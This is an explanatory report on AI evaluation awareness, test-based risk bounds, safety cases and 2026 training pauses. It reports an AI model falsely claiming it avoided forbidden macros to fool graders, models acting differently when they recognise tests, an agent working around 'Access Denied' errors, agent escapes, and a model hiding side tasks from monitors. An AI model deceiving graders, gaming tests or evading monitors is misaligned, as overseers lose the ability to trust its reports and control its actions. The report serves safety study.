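In an example Anthropic gives from training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (small automation scripts). It used them anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The output of a tool that turns the model's internal activity into words described the line as a trick to mislead whatever checked the work, although the model never mentioned grading in its own output. Anthropic calls this rare and did not test whether the unstated awareness of grading caused the behaviour.

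Later Anthropic models score higher on a different measure, which counts a transcript only if internal evidence links test awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures shouldn't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because considering that a situation might be a test is easier than acting on that possibility.

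Models from several developers are getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) accepts that more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests. Infobae reports that they notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

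These figures may still be too low. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test biases the statistics only if it behaves differently as a result. To find out whether this happens, Anthropic recorded the internal activity of an early version of Mythos Preview on pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent knew it was in a test. The difference between the recordings gave a direction in that activity that corresponds to test awareness. Anthropic then suppressed that direction and ran its automated behavioural tests again.

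Anthropic found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly because the model cooperated more with human misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and the model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 normally did. This is fairly reassuring, since it suggests that the good results weren't mainly due to the model knowing it was being tested. But the suppression was only partial, because stronger suppression made the model's output degenerate, and the final version of the model may differ.

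OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models performed in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In one test, agents had to respect warnings they came across while working. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test than in anonymised records of OpenAI's coding product, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' output included statements that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

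The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than knowing it was a test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and only six models were tested, but the experiment makes it hard to dismiss the effect as a coincidence.

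In a small experiment by peralice, adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment. If the finding holds up, results from the same test need different corrections for two successive versions of a model.

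These results mean that a developer can't apply one standard correction for test awareness. Models may look safer or less safe in tests than they are in use, and the difference can depend on the version and on which test the model believes it is taking. OpenAI has started to track this difference, which should help for behaviour that is common enough to count in real use. Transluce, an outside research group, is also checking how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in six weeks of work inside OpenAI (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Neither effort can measure the difference for a failure that has never happened in use.

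### What recognition does to a bound

Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Only the runs in which it suspects nothing then say anything about its behaviour in use. If it recognises a share a of the tests, and the remaining runs are a fair sample of use, the rule of three becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If a model recognises 29% of 3,000 clean runs as tests, the rate reported for Mythos Preview, then 2,130 runs count and the bound is only slightly weaker, at about 1 in 710 instead of 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 95% of the tests about shutdown, 3,000 such tests would leave 150 useful runs and a bound of 1 in 50. If it recognised all of them, the developer could not get a bound by running more tests.

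The calculation also overstates what the tests show, because the runs that the model didn't recognise as tests aren't a random selection. They may be the ones that gave it no incentive to misbehave. More testing reduces sampling error but not this bias. A developer that could run a million tests would probably learn more from a few thousand that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

### Which unseen failures statistics can bound

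| Unseen failure | What test results can establish |
|---|---|
| A specified failure that is rare in ordinary use | An upper bound of about 3 / n, or a forecast from near misses, if tests resemble use and staff recognise the failure |
| A new kind of failure in the conditions tested | A rough chance that the next run shows one, but not how harmful it would be |
| A flaw that auditors could have found but missed | A rough count, usually too low |
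| A flaw in a blind spot that all the auditors share | No bound |
| A failure that needs longer tasks, other tools or more agents than the tests include | No bound until somebody tests those conditions |
| A failure that appears only when the model believes nobody is testing it | No bound from tests the model recognises |
| A failure introduced by the next version | No bound without a separate argument that the versions are alike |

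The rule of three can bound the rate of a failure nobody has imagined, as long as the failure can occur in the tests at the same rate as in use and staff would notice it. A tester who counts "anything seriously wrong" as a failure gets a bound on the combined rate of all such failures. Statistics can therefore deal with some unknown unknowns, despite complaints that they can't. But most of the loss of control scenarios that worry people fall in the lower rows of the table, where no number of clean runs helps.

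Monitored use avoids some of these problems, since it samples real tasks and gives the model fewer artificial clues. If failures can be repaired, a developer can start with a few users, count what goes wrong, and tighten the bound as use grows. This doesn't work for irreversible failures. A bound of 1 in 1,000 per use is far too weak for them, and the developer would have no observation to correct it until a catastrophe had happened.

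## Safety cases and decisions under incomplete evidence

A developer has to decide whether to continue training a model or release it, even though no number of clean test runs can fill every gap in the evidence. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They are common in nuclear power and aviation.

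*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a risk framework applies to all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one system. A developer could use a safety case to explain how it followed its framework, including the parts that need judgement, such as deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting and breaks it into smaller claims, each narrow enough for evidence to support. It also needs an argument for why the evidence supports each claim, which people often leave out. For example, a low score on a stealth test can be evidence that an agent can't evade the developer's monitor, but the safety case must also argue that the agent tried its best and that the monitor in the test works like the one in use.

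A defeater is a specific reason why a step in a safety case might fail. For example, an agent's score on a stealth test may be misleading because the agent saw the test in training. The people writing the safety case can answer a defeater with new evidence or make a weaker claim. Otherwise, they should record the doubt for whoever makes the decision.

### Inability, control and alignment

miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review written with the help of Claude, describes three types of argument that developers combine:

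- Inability: the model lacks the capabilities to cause the harm.
- Control: safeguards would detect and stop the model even if it tried.
- Alignment: the model has no goals or tendencies that would lead it to try.

Inability is the simplest safety argument and the one that rising capability weakens most directly. METR relied mainly on inability when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could complete tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes half the time. If a certain kind of sabotage requires the skill to complete 40-hour tasks, the model falls short by a factor of 15, or about 3.9 doublings. The inability argument then lasts about 16 months for models on the recent trend, if task length keeps doubling every four months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, whose equivalent task length is 12 hours, it lasts about seven months. The real margin is probably smaller, because a model that gets many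 attempts at sabotage doesn't need to succeed half the time.

The evidence for inability also gets weaker as models become more capable. Testers have to assume that the model did its best, and a more capable model can underperform more convincingly. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it was "not yet obvious" how to write a safety case against some threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities.

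The other two arguments, control and alignment, also have weaknesses. According to miclchen, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a hidden side task in its written reasoning in 26% of cases, down from 74% for earlier models. It evaded the monitor in only 18% of runs with extended thinking, but in 46% when its working notes were fully hidden. The control argument therefore depends partly on being able to read the model's reasoning. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, the argument that a system "would not try" may address sabotage but not loss of control.

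### A worked case for a coding agent

In an invented example, a company's engineers want to use a new AI agent to write and change the company's code. Much of the evidence in the example is modelled on OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its own coding agents, which miclchen summarises. The safety case's main claim is that, over the next three months, the agent will not leave the company unable to control its code.

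| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is bad at hiding a second task | It got a hidden task past a monitor in 18% of test runs | It may have held back, and one success could be enough |
| 2. A monitor would catch it | The monitor covers 99.9% of coding traffic and flagged every case that employees reported | The remaining 0.1% comes mostly from unusual set-ups |
| 3. The agent doesn't attempt sabotage | Staff saw none in five months of monitored use of similar agents | The monitor may miss subtle sabotage |
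| 4. Staff can stop the agent and undo its changes | Timed drills; a full history of the code | Nobody can recall data that the agent has sent outside |
| 5. The case covers every route to the harm that matters | A hazard analysis and two workshops | There is a scenario we have not considered |

These figures make the monitoring look better than it is. If the 0.1% applies to sessions, up to 10,000 in every 10 million go unmonitored, and those may be the strangest ones. OpenAI's monitor caught everything employees reported, but employees mostly report behaviour that is easy to notice, so this is weak evidence that it catches subtle cases. The monitor also caught every attempt in a test with planted sabotage, but OpenAI called that test "unrealistically easy" and can't confidently estimate how many real cases the monitor misses.

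OpenAI also found an agent that tried to get around "Access Denied" errors by encoding commands and splitting them into pieces, which the developer's instructions had encouraged. An agent can therefore undermine controls without intending sabotage, so the safety case would need either a broader claim 3 or a more limited conclusion.

Claims 1 to 3 partly back one another up, but claim 5 has to hold whether or not the others do. The defeater for claim 5 is unusual because the authors can't refute it and anyone could raise it against any safety case. However, they can reduce how much depends on whether it is true.

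An independent search is one way to test claim 5. People who didn't write the safety case look for routes it leaves out, using methods its writers didn't use, and record what they find. If they find three new routes in a week, claim 5 is false as it stands. If they find none, the company can be somewhat more confident in the claim, as long as the searchers don't share the writers' assumptions.

The company can also add safeguards that work regardless of the cause. One example is OpenAI's Control Room, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It can cut off a research model's output at the level of the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room goes down, output from frontier research workloads stops too. OpenAI can therefore interrupt a model's unforeseen plan as easily as a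 foreseen one, provided the model is still on OpenAI's machines.

Early detection helps only if people act before the harm is done. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors caught the escape of 20 September within minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alarms covered this one, that was about five times as long as allowed. The 35-second stop made little difference until someone gave the command. OpenAI now halts the work automatically when its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

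The company has to foresee less when it can undo the agent's actions. Engineers can restore yesterday's code without knowing why the agent changed it. They can replace a leaked password, but they can't take back a leaked customer file. So the company could let the agent edit code freely but require a person's approval before it sends anything outside the company or deletes a backup. It would then need a nearly complete list only for the actions nobody can undo.

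To see how these answers combine, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an unlisted scenario occurs during the three months, a 1 in 5 chance that staff then fail to stop it in time, and a 1 in 10 chance that the resulting damage is irreparable:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

The two later figures have to be estimates for unlisted scenarios, where authors are most likely to be too optimistic. A monitor that catches 80% of the sabotage its designers imagined may catch a much smaller share of sabotage they did not anticipate.

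### OpenAI's requirement for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

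According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should review training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, set blocking thresholds for how often models recognise tests, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. The automated graders that reward a model shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide what it intends. Developers should also use versions of the model itself to attack every service it could touch during training, the kind of service through which agents escaped in July.

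The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought that following them fully would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he did not think it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, which is the weakness in claim 5. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. Investigators could then learn from near misses before any harm occurs.

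By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and started requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases. No completed safety case seems to be public, so outsiders can't judge how closely the company follows its own guidelines.

The November account describes four layers of protection: alignment, security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. OpenAI relies on them to different degrees in research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. It continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment or contact agents they are meant to be separated from.

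Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI recognises this as a big change in risk and relies less on isolation and more on alignment. The safety case therefore shifts from control towards alignment just as the model gains much more access. Much depends on the safety review between these two stages, but much of its evidence comes from alignment tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests. OpenAI also replays records of real coding work, which should reduce this problem.

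### Published cases and what reviewers found

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the closest thing to a published safety case for loss of control. They rely heavily on control arguments, according to miclchen. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and noted that the evidence was inconclusive.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, described earlier, show that the format is useful, because METR could say which part of the argument failed. They also show that a developer can be right about the risk for the wrong reasons. That may do no harm at first, but the developer won't know what change in the model would make its conclusion false.

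### Three criticisms and the replies

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because its writers assumed a plane with a long flying record was safe anyway. Defenders of safety cases reply that defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong, exist to counter this bias. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why. These measures work only if the dissenters have enough time and standing, and if somebody has to answer them.

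A second criticism is that nobody can reliably quantify confidence in a safety case. Suppose a case depends on five claims that must all hold, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, they should be about 77% sure of the whole case. If not, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Even the 95% figures are mostly impressions, and for a claim like "we have listed every route" there is hardly any record to base them on. The best reply is that a developer without a safety case has the same doubts but less idea where they lie. The structure of a case shows which claim is weakest, even if nobody can say how weak. A developer shouldn't reduce the case to a single reassuring percentage.

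The developer that writes a safety case may also decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The training guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that veto power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

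A developer knows its system best, so it makes sense for its staff to write the safety case. Nuclear operators also write their own, but a regulator decides whether the reactor may run. AI developers have started to allow outside assessments. In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An assessor that can criticise a decision is useful but has less power than a regulator that can refuse permission.

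### Who has to prove what

Under most risk frameworks, development continues until somebody shows that a model has crossed a threshold, so it usually goes ahead when evidence is missing. A safety case reverses this default by requiring the developer to show that going ahead is acceptable, which makes missing evidence a reason to stop. Much of the disagreement about unforeseen risks is about which default to use.

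thezvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI starts from the position that its training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would have the company guarantee first that training won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If that guarantee is hard to give, he regards this as the company's problem. thezvi takes a middle position. Some expected damage is acceptable if it is well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay, but not if the damage could be unbounded.

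A simple calculation shows why the default matters. A delay is worth its cost when

(reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × (harm) > (cost of delay).

Suppose a six-week delay would cost the developer and its customers $3 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so training continues if critics have to show that the delay would reduce the risk by that much, and stops if the developer has to show that it wouldn't. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so it would delay too little if it counted only its own losses.

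However, a demand for proof of complete safety would stop everything, because no developer can refute the defeater to claim 5. A more workable rule would require more evidence as the possible harm becomes harder to repair and falls more on people who never agreed to it. Under such a rule, a company would need only fairly modest evidence to try an agent on code it can restore, but much more to give the agent tools for attacking real networks.

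Governments may impose their own default. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards, according to thezvi. The investor David Sacks has objected that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but most had years of accident records to base their rules on.

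### What the companies did

In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in several ways.

| Measure | Prompted by | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning of its next release for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run (announced in August) | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards |
| Anthropic pauses training of some unreleased models (announced around 1 September) | Two incidents reported in late July | After several weeks |
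| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | An agent reaching the internet | OpenAI has investigated the cause and added two independent blocks |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Poor results in alignment tests | No release planned, though OpenAI may train further from the same base model |
| Anthropic moves pre-training of its next model from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic | January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
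| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors (announced on 30 November) | Concern about AI systems improving themselves | The 14 days are over |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says only that Anthropic's earlier pause lasted several weeks. The first three measures in the table each followed an incident, so they show that the companies will stop after something has gone wrong, but don't show whether they will stop because the evidence is incomplete.

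The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was based on tests, not an accident. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi adds that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Giving up a product that misleads its customers is fairly easy, so withholding a model that customers loved but that staff couldn't show to be safe would be a harder test of the policy.

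Anthropic's 14-day wait is the measure best suited to unforeseen risks because it applies even if nobody has found a problem. It gives staff time to notice one before the new model helps build the next. Business Standard describes the wait as an experiment, and Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The record of 2026 suggests that the longer wait would be much better. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is within the 14 days, but it took six to eleven weeks to learn about the Medicare portal. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its contractor filters.

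The wait also ends on a set date, regardless of what staff have learned by then. A safety case would be a better condition, but as Business Standard notes, there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Until there is one, a fixed period is at least something outsiders could check. Anthropic's pre-training delay depends on evidence, but Anthropic alone decides whether the evidence is good enough.

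### The costs of delay and the case against it

The main argument against delay is that one developer's pause achieves little if others carry on. If a cautious developer falls behind, a less careful one may build the most capable model and set the industry's practices. When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. The new policy promised a delay only if the company's leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

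This argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle of a developer that trains a new frontier model every six months by at most 8%. Anthropic also delayed its next model in November although its rivals hadn't promised to do the same, so developers evidently have some room for caution despite competition. A company that isn't ahead may have less. In September, thezvi thought Anthropic had a clear edge and room to hold back.

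OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that companies don't fall behind by taking more precautions, but has left open how anyone would enforce them. Under its own framework, The Decoder reported, OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Competition could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker evidence for releasing a model, even though the model would be no safer than before.

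Delay can also hinder safety work. When OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models in September, it stopped collecting some of the evidence it needed about them. Customers are also worse off if a withheld model would have been safer or more useful than the one they have.

Whether a delay reduces risk depends on what staff do with the time. Amodei says that Anthropic moved people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a better defence of the delay than a general appeal to caution, but outsiders cannot tell how much safer the company became without knowing how serious the issues were. The issues also existed while Anthropic was training and using earlier models, so any safety case that assumed its systems were secure had thousands of unrecorded defeaters.
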